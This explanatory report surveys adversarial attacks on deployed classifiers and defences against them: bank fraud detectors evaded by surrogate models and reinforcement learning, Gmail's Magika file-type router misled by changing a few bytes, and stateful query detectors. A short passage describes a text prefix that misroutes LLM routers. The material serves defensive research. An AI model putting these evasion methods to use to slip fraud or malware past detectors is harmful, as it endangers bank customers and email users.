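In the 20-transfer plan, the surrogate accepted 58.5 per cent of the planned transfers, so the attacker made about 11.7 per victim. If the detector judged each transfer independently, the chance of catching at least one would be

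$$1 - p^{\,n} = 1 - 0.63^{11.7} \approx 0.995,$$

where $p$ is the evasion rate and $n$ the number of transfers. In the 5-transfer plan, the surrogate accepted 69.7 per cent, or about 3.5 transfers per victim, and the same formula gives $1 - 0.62^{3.5} \approx 0.81$. The middle plan, with about five transfers and an evasion rate of 60 per cent, gives 0.92.

The observed detection rates were 93, 68 and 84 per cent, all lower than predicted. The transfers are not independent, because those from one account share a history. If a customer's habits hide one fraud, they will probably hide the next one too. Suppose that every transfer passes for 7 per cent of victims, and that the detector passes 60 per cent of transfers from the other victims' accounts. The average evasion rate is then still 63 per cent, but the detector catches only about 93 per cent of attacks, as observed. The number of transfers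 also varied between victims, which widens the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

The neural network's misses cluster much more. If they were independent, an evasion rate of 85 per cent over 11.7 transfers would mean that it caught 85 per cent of attacks, but it caught 44 per cent. A bank that measured only the share of individual frauds its detector caught would miss this difference between the two models.

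Detection also often came late. In the 20-transfer plan, the attacker took about €650,000 from 80 victims despite the random forest, or just over three successful transfers per victim. At an evasion rate of 63 per cent, 11.7 transfers per victim would have brought in more than twice as much, so the researchers seem to have stopped counting an account's losses once the detector flagged it.

Carminati and colleagues think these odds would deter a real thief, who would have about a 32 per cent chance of finishing even the 5-transfer plan on one account undetected. If accounts were independent, the chance of raising no alarm on ten of them would be $0.32^{10}$, or about one in 90,000. A marketplace seller loses very little when a photograph is refused, whereas a flagged transfer can freeze the account and start an investigation.

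### Mimicry and learning on the job

Genuine transactions also let an attacker use mimicry, generating frauds that fit a model of how customers behave. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already tested mimicry against Banksealer and found it feasible for an attacker who knew the structure of the bank's models.

Mimicry has a practical advantage over a surrogate because the attacker needs no labelled frauds. Fraud is so rare that almost any leaked sample of transactions consists mostly of genuine ones.

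Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, doubt that many thieves could get the data needed for the earlier attacks. Labelled fraud data are hard to obtain, and those attacks also required malware on the victim's device to reveal past transactions, which is much more work than stealing or cloning a card. The researchers therefore designed an attack on card payments that starts with no transaction data.

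FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. For each stolen card, the program sets the values of the fields it controls, submits the payment and learns whether the detector accepted it. Each query is a fraudulent payment, so the attacker has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that work. The attacker does not know the history-based features, such as the card's average spending or the record of frauds at a shop's payment terminal.

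Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments, a public set of about 250,000 real European card payments, and purely artificial data. Each target combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected extreme values. They compared the attack with a simple form of mimicry, which fitted a statistical distribution to genuine transactions and drew frauds from it. They admit that this comparison favoured mimicry, since FRAUD-RLA had no genuine transactions to work from.

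The table gives the percentage of frauds that passed, averaged over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. The mimicry column shows the best result from several distributions.

| Data and what the attacker controls | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, every feature | Random forest | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Simulated, every feature | Neural network | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
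| Simulated, all but the card and terminal histories, which are hidden | Random forest | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Simulated, all but the card and terminal histories, which are hidden | Neural network | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |
| Real, a quarter of features (half hidden, a quarter known but fixed) | Random forest | 46 | 57 | 64 | 34 |
| Real, a quarter of features (half hidden, a quarter known but fixed) | Neural network | 88 | 94 | 96 | 26 |

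The first row shows how much genuine data help an attacker. A thief who controlled every feature and had studied genuine transactions succeeded 86 per cent of the time from the start. The program without such data failed in about 255 of its first 300 attempts and was still less successful after 4,000. A mimicry model fitted to 1,000 transactions did about as well as one fitted to the whole training set.

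A thief does not control every feature, though, and the third row is more realistic for a bank with a good detector. When the histories were out of reach, the attack got past the random forest at most 28 per cent of the time, with or without genuine data. That is not far above the 18 per cent of ordinary frauds the forest missed. Learning barely improved the result. Over 4,000 attempts, the detector would have refused about 2,900 payments, and in the study's model each refusal can also block the card.

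The neural network was far easier to evade. It caught 81 per cent of ordinary frauds on the simulated data, almost the same as the random forest, but nearly all of FRAUD-RLA's transactions soon got past it. In both this study and that of Carminati and colleagues, the random forest was harder to evade than the neural network, even where the two performed similarly on ordinary fraud.

The results on real payments need more caution. The publishers had anonymised the data, which removed the meaning of its features, so the researchers chose at random which ones to hide from the attacker. Unlike a bank's detectors, these were trained on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. The program also received the outcome of each attempt immediately.

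In practice, an investigator may block a card well after the software has accepted a payment, so acceptance is an unreliable sign that the fraud has succeeded (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, 2023). Banks also retrain their detectors as habits change, so an attacker who needs thousands of attempts may be learning about a model that the bank has already replaced. The 2025 paper lists delayed feedback, limits on how often a card can be used and fields with fixed categories as unsolved problems, and says that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system.

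### Does a fraud need to be invisible?

Attacks on images usually have to fool a person as well as a model. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this requirement makes no sense for payments, because investigators look only at the few transactions that the software ranks as most suspicious. Nobody reviews a fraud that gets past the software, so keeping changes small limits the attacker's options with no benefit.

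Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony took the opposite view in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021). They assumed that staff would check some fields of a suspicious application and ignore others, so they replaced the usual norms with a measure that gives more weight to changes in frequently checked fields.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 German loan applications, treating the rejected ones as frauds. Their model had correctly rejected 82 applications in the test set, and the attacks got all of them accepted. With the new measure, one attack changed 214 of the fields that the researchers assumed staff would check, down from 592. This reduced the average from about seven such fields per application to between two and three. No investigators took part in the experiment.

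They also ran the only live test in this group of studies. They used a surrogate to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to an unnamed production system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6 per cent). With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 27 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below the 100 per cent the attacks achieved on the researchers' own model, although the live system handled a different task.

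The two views conflict less than they seem to. The 6 accepted transactions bypassed human review, which fits the argument of Lunghi and colleagues. Resemblance to normal data matters for the other 38, because an investigator might still see them. A thief with a good surrogate has less reason to worry about investigators than one whose frauds often fail.

### Retraining on frauds that would have passed

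A defender can run the same screening first. Paladini, Monti and colleagues proposed this in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023) and tested it on an Italian bank's transfers from the same years as the earlier study. Their method takes random genuine transfers, keeps the amount and time, and replaces details that a thief cannot imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection. The bank runs these artificial frauds through its current detector, adds those the detector accepts to the training data with the label "fraud", and retrains the detector. It repeats this at every scheduled update.

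Over two simulated months in their tests, the thief robbed 30 customers using a surrogate model. Each fraud that the detector missed entered its training data as a genuine transfer, and the thief then took larger sums from the same accounts. The staged attack therefore combined evasion with poisoning, and their effects cannot be fully separated in the results.

The table shows averages over three attack strategies when the thief knew nothing about the target. "Victims protected" is the share of victims for whom the detector caught at least one fraud. The last column shows how much losses fell when the thief knew everything, including the retraining.

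| Detector | Victims protected, before and after | Money stolen, before and after | Fall in losses, fully informed thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 89% → 99% | €55,000 → €4,000 | 70% |
| XGBoost | 71% → 99% | €187,000 → €1,000 | 76% |
| Support vector machine | 61% → 97% | €291,000 → €25,000 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 63% → 90% | €256,000 → €63,000 | 56% |
| Neural network | 59% → 81% | €267,000 → €114,000 | 35% |
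| Active learning | 85% → 87% | €53,000 → €49,000 | 24% |

Retraining worked very well for some detectors but hardly at all for active learning, where losses rose by 32 per cent under one strategy. The fully informed thief still went undetected by using a copy of the retrained detector to screen out every transfer it would flag. Losses fell anyway, because fewer frauds passed this screening. As in the 2020 study, knowing only the target's features and update schedule gave the thief no consistent advantage, although it did help against the random forest, where the thief stole up to about 1.6 times as much.

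The defence worked best against the first theft from an account. Once the detector had missed one fraud and been trained on it, later frauds were harder to catch, and Paladini and colleagues say catching them may require a different method.

Two standard defences helped little. Anomaly detection, which removes unusual transfers from the training data, did not consistently reduce losses, as expected when the thief chooses transfers that look usual. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, tested on the neural network, raised losses by 13 per cent against an uninformed thief and cut them by about 4 to 6 per cent against better-informed ones. The method alters the aggregated features directly, so the resulting records probably look quite different from frauds made of real transfers.

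Zeng and colleagues judged adversarial training more favourably, finding it the strongest defence they tested. But their training examples came from the same family of attack as their main white-box test, whereas Paladini and colleagues trained on one kind of example and tested against another kind of attack. Together, the results suggest that a bank should train its detector on frauds that resemble the ones it expects. Zeng and colleagues also tried clipping extreme values before classification and found it unreliable.

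The main drawback of retraining is more false alarms. The number of legitimate transfers wrongly flagged rose by between 13 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. Before retraining, the detectors already flagged between 4.4 and 9.4 per cent of legitimate transfers, because Paladini and colleagues had tuned them to miss as little fraud as possible. The 2020 study assumed a bank could review only 1 per cent of transactions. For a bank with a million legitimate transfers a month and a false positive rate of 5 per cent before retraining, the increase means roughly 7,000 to 41,000 extra false alarms a month.

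Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how common such thieves are. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues warned that a bank which overestimates the threat will raise more false alarms or miss more ordinary frauds every day, in exchange for protection it rarely needs. Underestimating the threat leaves the bank exposed to the first thief who finds a working method.

The 2025 paper mentions that Lunghi and colleagues are studying a defence that might have smaller drawbacks, in which detectors are trained to rely mainly on features that a thief can neither control nor observe. Their simulations are somewhat encouraging, because hiding the card and terminal histories from the attacker kept the success rates of both attacks below 30 per cent against the random forest. The neural network had the same histories and failed almost completely, so a bank cannot assume that a detector uses such features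 well just because it receives them.

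## Gmail's file-type classifier: thirteen changed bytes

Gmail uses a separate model, Magika, to choose which malware scanner examines each attachment, so someone who emails a malicious file may be able to avoid the strictest scanner by misleading Magika. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) showed that changing 13 bytes of a file misled Magika in 90 per cent of cases. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, had the Gmail team's permission and sent malicious files only to their own accounts. They then tested six defences and helped Google put one of them into Gmail.

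### A model that chooses the scanner

Gmail scans attachments in three steps because scanners that specialise in one kind of file take too much time and computing power to run on every attachment. First, a fast check looks for the signatures of known malware. File-type classifiers, including Magika, then identify the file's type. Finally, Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs.

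If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file never reaches the PDF scanner and goes instead to one that wasn't built to recognise malicious PDFs. The attacker therefore only has to fool Magika, a small network that isn't trained to detect malware.

Let $r$ be the probability that the router picks the wrong scanner, $a$ the share of malware that the right scanner misses, and $b$ the share that a wrong one misses. The share that gets through is then

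$$r\,b + (1-r)\,a.$$

Suppose the right scanner misses 2 per cent of malware and a wrong one misses 95 per cent. If the router sends 1 per cent of files to the wrong scanner, 2.9 per cent of malware gets through. If an attacker raises that error rate to 90 per cent, 86 per cent gets through, even though both scanners work as before.

Google had good reasons to add the model. Attackers can easily fake a file's extension or its opening bytes, and MITRE's *Masquerading* lists disguising a file's type as a technique real attackers use. It cites a report of attackers delivering the IcedID malware using a "polyglot", a file that is valid as more than one type. The older identification tools rely on brittle handwritten rules. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe a line of JavaScript that the standard tool recognised only after they removed the spaces around an equals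 sign.

Google trained Magika on 24 million files of 113 types, and it scored 99 per cent on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed files and false matches. *Magika* (2024) reports that the model let Google send 11 per cent more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. The model handles hundreds of billions of files a week.

At that volume the model has to be quick. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, warn that administrators and users may switch off a detector that takes more than a few milliseconds per file. Magika takes about five milliseconds, and it saves time by reading only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Its developers warned in 2024 that attackers might mislead it with small perturbations, since anyone could download the model.

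Some companies similarly use a small, fast model to decide whether a question should go to a cheap language model or an expensive one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes a fixed piece of text that, when added to the front of almost any question, sends it to the expensive model, even if the attacker does not know which router the company uses. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that text optimised against one router can also mislead others. The damage is a larger bill rather than an infected computer, but as with Gmail, the attacker targets a component built for speed.

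### Five bytes, or thirteen if the file must still work

When the study began, Gmail ran the same version of Magika that Google had published. The researchers confirmed this by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results with the public model's. They therefore had white-box access to a component of a commercial service and did not need a surrogate model.

Raising a pixel's value by one makes it slightly brighter, but raising a byte by one can turn an "A" into a "B" or change an instruction in a program. A small numerical change to a byte can therefore be as disruptive as a large one, so the natural measure of a perturbation is the number of bytes changed. Nasr and colleagues adapted a method that two of them, Nasr and Carlini, had helped develop for finding text that makes language models misbehave. The adapted method uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence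 the classifier's answer, tries replacements, keeps the most misleading one and repeats.

The first attack did not require the altered files to still open. Of 1,130 files, ten of each type, Magika misclassified more than half after fewer than three changes, 90 per cent after five, and nearly all after ten.

These numbers are so low mainly because Magika reads so little of each file. Five bytes are one in a million of a five-megabyte file, but about 0.3 per cent of the bytes that the model reads. Nasr and colleagues put the usual range for such attacks at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the input, so by that standard Magika is not unusually fragile. Each changed byte can also take any of 256 values, while the attacks on Google Cloud Vision could shift each colour value by only 12 or 16 levels.

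Because a file that no longer opens is useless to an attacker, the researchers repeated the test using only changes that kept the file valid. They tested seven common types: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. With enough changes, they misled Magika on every file. Changing thirteen bytes was enough for 90 per cent of the files, and Office documents needed the most changes.

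The five-byte and thirteen-byte figures come from tests on different sets of files, so the difference between them does not show how many more bytes must change to keep a file valid. The five-byte figure is an average over 113 file types, while the thirteen-byte figure covers only seven and is raised by Office documents. The researchers ran the altered malware only for the files in their Gmail demonstration, and did not check whether its harmful behaviour survived in every format.

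### One PDF through Gmail

The 90 per cent figure is for Magika alone. To test Gmail's whole pipeline, the researchers used a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. They altered the file until Magika no longer classified it as a PDF, then emailed it to a second account of their own, where it arrived.

The researchers had to do more than mislead Magika. Gmail rejected any file with an ".exe" extension before Magika could examine it, and a malicious PDF with a ".pdf" extension seemed to go straight to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika would have classified it. The researchers therefore had to remove the extension and also get past an older rule-based tool that identifies file types.

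Removing the extension makes the attack less useful. Without it, some operating systems will fail to match the file to the right program, and some recipients will hesitate to open the attachment. The test of a single PDF shows that a malicious file could get through, but the study gives no success rate for Gmail as a whole.

### Surrogates trained on real files

Google could end the white-box attack by using an unpublished version of Magika. An attacker would then need the staged attack, with surrogate models trained offline on genuine data.

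Nasr and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the model's design and training method but has neither the private model nor its exact training files. Genuine files are much easier to get than genuine bank transactions. The researchers collected 20 million files from GitHub, where programmers share code, and VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Magika's training files came from the same two sources. An attacker might manage with far fewer, because Fratantonio and colleagues found that 10,000 examples per type were enough for an F1 score above 99 per cent on non-text formats.

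The simplest defence is to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new model private. Against this defence, an attacker who trained one surrogate and changed ten bytes succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with at least 90 per cent when attacking the model directly.

As the attacker trained more surrogates, the protection weakened and the success rate approached that of the direct attack. A perturbation that misleads one network may depend on chance details of its training, but one that misleads many networks probably relies on something they all learned from the files, which the private model has probably learned too. Giving the private model a different architecture helped against an attacker with a single surrogate, but training surrogates with varied architectures raised the success rate again.

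Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in 6 days and 21 hours on one powerful consumer graphics card. At that speed, training 512 surrogates would take nearly ten years on one card, or about five weeks on a hundred. An attacker could probably stop training each surrogate much earlier, since Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data.

### Hiding which bytes the model reads

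Google could also keep secret which parts of a file the private model reads. Nasr and colleagues moved the three slices by up to a few hundred bytes and changed their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. Attacks built on a single surrogate then transferred much less often.

An attacker can respond by training surrogates on many guesses. With up to 4,096 guesses, the success rate rose above 90 per cent. Few of them could have matched the real slices exactly, but a close guess is probably good enough. A 512-byte slice that is off by 100 bytes still shares 412 bytes with the real one, and many of the attacker's changes will fall in the shared part.

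The researchers also considered an attacker who sends test files to the private model and uses its outputs to narrow down the positions. This reduced the number of surrogates needed, but the attack still took more resources than one against a model with known slices. Google could also monitor the queries.

Retraining, changing the architecture and hiding the slices barely affect accuracy on ordinary files. That accuracy matters to a service with billions of users, and losing some of it was a drawback of the next defence.

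### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training teaches a model the correct labels of adversarial examples, and Nasr and colleagues call it the most successful defence in the field. They used the public version of Magika to build the examples and trained private versions to withstand changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes.

The resulting models resisted changes up to the size they had trained on. As changes grew beyond that size, the attacks soon succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99 per cent without adversarial training to 97 per cent after training on changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90 per cent after training on up to 15.

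A two-point loss of accuracy triples the share of ordinary files that Magika gets wrong. In the earlier example, with scanners that miss 2 and 95 per cent, raising the router's error rate from 1 to 3 per cent would let through 4.8 per cent of ordinary malware instead of 2.9. An error rate of 10 per cent would let through 11.3 per cent. The defence would therefore help attackers who don't try to mislead the router, who surely far outnumber those who do. A determined attacker could also train surrogates in the same way, so Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence.

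Results are more mixed for classifiers that detect malware directly. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) cites work by Lucas and colleagues in which adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks from 90 to 5 per cent but took 8 to 12 times as long as ordinary training. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), adversarial training slightly raised the accuracy of a classifier that separated malware from harmless programs. Magika may have lost more accuracy because it has to choose among 113 file types, some of them hard to tell apart, while that classifier has only two classes.

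In the same experiments, training on examples made with gradients left the attacks succeeding about 72 per cent of the time, because real changes to programs look different. Training on realistic changes made the classifier fully robust in the tests. Paladini and colleagues' work on bank fraud also suggests that the choice of training examples matters.

### Making the gradients disagree

Transfer depends on similar gradients, so a company that publishes one model and deploys another could try to make their gradients differ. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) proposed this for companies that run a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. In tests on 19 such pairs of image classifiers, an attacker who had the small model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to mislead the large one.

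Their defence, "similarity unpairing", gives the public model some further training with a second goal:

$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \lambda\, S.$$

$L_{\text{error}}$ measures the public model's mistakes, $S$ measures how closely its gradients align with the private model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$. Training minimizes the sum, which keeps the public model accurate while making its gradients less aligned with the private model's. In Hong and colleagues' tests, 50 to 80 per cent fewer adversarial examples transferred.

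Nasr and colleagues applied this unpairing method to Magika with little loss of accuracy. It helped against an attacker who used only the published model. But an attacker can also train surrogate models with the same method, and the number of bytes needed for 90 per cent success fell sharply as more surrogates were used.

Hong and colleagues thought current methods could not make a model truly robust, and aimed only to publish a second model without making attacks easier. A company could fully achieve this by training the public model separately, on different data and with a different design, since an attacker could have done the same without the company's help. But the company would then have to maintain two training systems, and the public model would probably be less accurate.

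### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that worked combines hidden preprocessing with making models differ. The software scrambles a file's 1,536 bytes with a secret key and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, before the private model reads them. The model learns file types from the scrambled bytes, and the software uses the same key for every new file.

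AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's input is 96 blocks long. The cipher normally puts each block through at least ten rounds of substitution and mixing. After ten rounds, changing a single input bit would change the whole block unpredictably, leaving the model little to learn from. Nasr and colleagues therefore used a modified version with only one round, which kept accuracy close to normal. Accuracy fell significantly as they added more rounds.

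The researchers had the cipher scramble each block independently, so identical blocks always produce the same result. Cryptographers avoid this mode for secret messages because it leaves patterns in the message visible, but a classifier relies on those patterns. The scrambled opening blocks of different PDFs, for instance, look much the same. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used a mode that makes each block depend on the ones before it.

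An attacker who doesn't know the key can still train surrogates with other keys. The researchers trained 512 of them on similar files and looked for changes that misled them all at once. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

Guessing worked against the hidden slices but fails here for two reasons. AES has at least $2^{128}$ possible keys, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the right one. A wrong key is also much less useful than a slightly misplaced slice, because it scrambles the bytes differently throughout. The attacker can still change the file but can't predict how the change will affect the model's input. This is similar to choosing the signs at random in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, which would cancel most of the effect.

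The defence stops most of the attacks, but 20 per cent still succeed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of these are ordinary errors rather than attacks that transferred, because the defended model still makes mistakes when many bytes change, even at random.

One round of scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has added the defence to Gmail, so Gmail's version of Magika differs from the public one.

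Keyed inputs predate this study. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed using a key to scramble small squares of each picture before both training and use. According to *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024), later work found that some of these methods make adversarial examples transfer less between models with different keys, even when the models share an architecture.

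In the image tests of *DRIFT* (2025), defences that alter the input without a secret key, such as JPEG compression, left accuracy close to zero once the attacker took them into account. A keyed defence can survive that test because the attacker may know everything about the method except the key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) likewise evaluates its detector against an attacker who knows all of it except one secret string of bits and has to plan for many possible strings.

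### What the key does not protect

An attacker who searches on the defended model itself doesn't need an attack that transfers from another model. In the researchers' tests, these direct attacks succeeded more often than transfer attacks, and the researchers accept that an attacker who can make many queries could still get past the defence. That attacker would have to send a long series of files to Google's servers, where the company could watch for them.

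An attacker who stole the key and the model's parameters would also regain full access. Google could not then simply switch to a new key, because the model was trained on files scrambled with the old one and would need retraining for each new key.

The defence also protects only those who use it. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published a month after the study, reports more than a million downloads a month for the public version. Anyone who routes files with the published model unchanged is in the position Gmail was in, because an attacker can inspect every parameter. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence so that others can train a private version.

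The scrambling may not suit other tasks. The researchers think it worked because file types differ so much that the differences survive it. In a task with subtler patterns, such as telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones, it might destroy what the model needs to learn. The researchers recommend testing it before relying on it elsewhere.

### Whether the number of bytes matters

Nasr and colleagues doubt that the number of changed bytes, their main measure, is a good guide to how hard an attack is to notice. Limiting the size of a change makes sense for a photograph, because a person may look at it and a heavily altered picture may no longer show the same thing. People don't look at the bytes of a PDF, so a change of 100 bytes is no more obvious than a change of 10. Malware authors already produce many variants of a program by encrypting or repacking it, and each variant remains malware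 however many bytes have changed.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had made a broader version of this criticism seven years earlier, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that most research on defences assumed the altered input must be almost indistinguishable from an original the attacker did not choose, a rule that few real attackers follow. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had done much to establish the small-change approach with his fast gradient sign method.

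They proposed asking instead what a particular attacker has to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate heavy cropping. A malware author must keep the program working, and human perception may not matter. The thieves in Lunghi and colleagues' study of card payments are in a similar position because nobody reviews a payment that the software accepts.

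So 50 bytes should not be treated as a safe limit for Gmail. An attacker has no reason to stop there, and most common formats leave room for many more changes. The count is still useful for comparing defences, because the same attacker needed five bytes against the public model but succeeded only 20 per cent of the time with 50 against the private one. It also shows how little of a file determined which scanner would examine it.

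## Stateful detection: judging a sequence of queries instead of one input

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example directly on a defended model, such as Gmail's keyed version of Magika, has to send it a long series of similar inputs. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that checks whether an account's recent queries look like such a search, rather than whether a single image looks odd. Detectors that judge one input at a time had a poor record, and Carlini and Wagner had broken ten of them two years earlier.

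Such a search is easy to recognise because the target receives hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture, which ordinary customers seldom send. Chen and colleagues assumed that the service returns only a label and that opening an account requires a resource such as a valid credit card or phone number. They measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose while producing one adversarial example, and did not expect to make attacks impossible.

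### An encoder, a store and a threshold

The detector keeps a separate store of recent queries for each account. It can't usefully compare raw pixels, because shifting a picture slightly to one side changes almost every pixel value. The researchers therefore trained an encoder, a small network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. They trained it on pairs of pictures, with the penalty

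$$\|e_1-e_2\|^2 + \max\!\big(0,\; 10-\|e_3-e_4\|^2\big).$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the lists for a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it, such as a rotated or brighter one, while $e_3$ and $e_4$ are the lists for two different photographs. The first term pulls the lists for a photograph and its copy together, and the second pushes the lists for different photographs apart until the distance between them reaches $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

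When a new query arrives, the detector encodes it, finds the 50 closest encodings stored for that account, and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The service then deletes all the account's stored encodings and closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query was flagged.

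Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless data. They treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as a stream of queries in random order and chose the threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of them. They averaged over 50 neighbours because using more would have allowed only a slightly wider threshold at the same false positive rate and delayed the first possible detection.

A made-up example with three neighbours instead of 50 and a threshold of 2 shows how the rule behaves.

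| What the customer sends | Three smallest distances | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | 6.9, 7.4, 8.2 | 7.5 | Passes |
| Holiday photographs, one of them twice by mistake | 0, 7.4, 8.2 | 5.2 | Passes |
| Small variations on one picture | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | Flagged |
| Stills from a fixed camera | 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6 | Flagged |

Averaging over several neighbours keeps the detector from flagging a customer who uploads a photograph twice, but it does not help the owner of the camera, whose traffic the detector cannot distinguish from an attack.

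### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, but a service that receives ten million harmless queries a day would get

$$0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

false flags daily. Suppose that ten attackers are also at work and that each triggers 288 flags, the average for one of the attacks in the study. Only 2,880 of the 12,880 flags would then be correct, or about 22 per cent.

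Each flag also closes an account. If every query carried an independent risk of 0.1 per cent, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated photographs would have a 63 per cent chance of losing the account. The real risk is probably lower, because the researchers set that rate on a stream of 50,000 pictures, and a smaller store contains fewer close neighbours.

To limit false flags to ten a day, the service would need a false-positive rate of one in a million. A sample of 50,000 images is too small to set a threshold for that rate, since even the 0.1 per cent threshold depended on only about 50 of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate than theirs, and noted that some research on detecting adversarial examples had accepted a rate of about 5 per cent.

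### What an attack costs in accounts

The researchers tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92 per cent accuracy. In the main tests, the attacker aimed for one particular wrong label and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. One attack was the label-only version of the random-noise search by Ilyas and colleagues. Another, the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, staying just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The researchers let each attack continue after a flag and counted the flags, since a real attacker would have lost an account at each one.

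| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average flags | Queries per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-noise search | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Random-noise search, best disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Attack through a surrogate model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge a new one, and it empties its store after each flag, so it can flag at most once every 51 queries. It reached that rate against both ordinary attacks.

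The third row shows the researchers' own attempt to beat their detector. They disguised each query so that the account's history looked more varied while the classifier's answers remained useful. The most effective disguise still triggered 97 flags per success, down from 6,377. Most of that drop came from a more efficient search, which used about 24 times fewer queries. The disguise itself reduced flags per query by less than a factor of three. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, the same attack triggered only 12 flags, so with the encoder the attacker needed about eight times as many accounts.

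The strength of the deterrent depends on the price of an account, which Chen and colleagues did not give. The disguised attack cost about $20 in query fees at Google Cloud Vision's rate of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Adding 97 accounts would bring the total to about $117 at $1 each, or nearly $2,000 at $20 each.

They estimated the time and money an attacker would need to keep using a single account, assuming the attacker somehow knew which queries would raise a flag. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, this attacker would have to wait for the stored queries to expire 97 times, which takes more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, the attack would need about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500. The defender would pay little for storage, since a customer who sent the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which cost about 14 cents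 a month to keep.

### Attacks too short to leave a history

The surrogate attack in the table succeeded only 14 per cent of the time, even though it aimed only for the next most likely label, an easier goal than the other attacks had. It did badly partly because the attacker had to train the surrogate from scratch on the target's answers to queries around one picture. Chen and colleagues thought that a better use of surrogates might produce a stealthier attack.

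Pretrained surrogates have since done that for photographs. The most efficient attacks on Google Cloud Vision needed one to three queries per picture on average, so a detector that needs 50 stored queries before it can make a decision cannot flag them. Queries about different pictures are too dissimilar for the detector to count them together.

Chen and colleagues said they could not detect attacks made without queries, and proposed adding a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models. This cut the error rate on transferred fast-gradient-sign examples from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent. But it also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent, nearly doubling the mistakes ordinary customers would see.

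The detector also depends on the service hiding its scores. When the classifier returned a score for every label, the researchers found an attack that succeeded despite the detector. Several of the commercial services in the earlier experiments returned scores.

### Many accounts and small datasets

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) reran the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10 in *Blacklight*, which presents their rival detector with one store shared by all accounts. The 2019 detector detected each of five attacks after 52 to 54 queries on average, but flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the queries in each. That figure follows from the design, because one flag per 51 queries is 1.96 per cent. When the service rejected the flagged queries and the attacker carried on, 78 to 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

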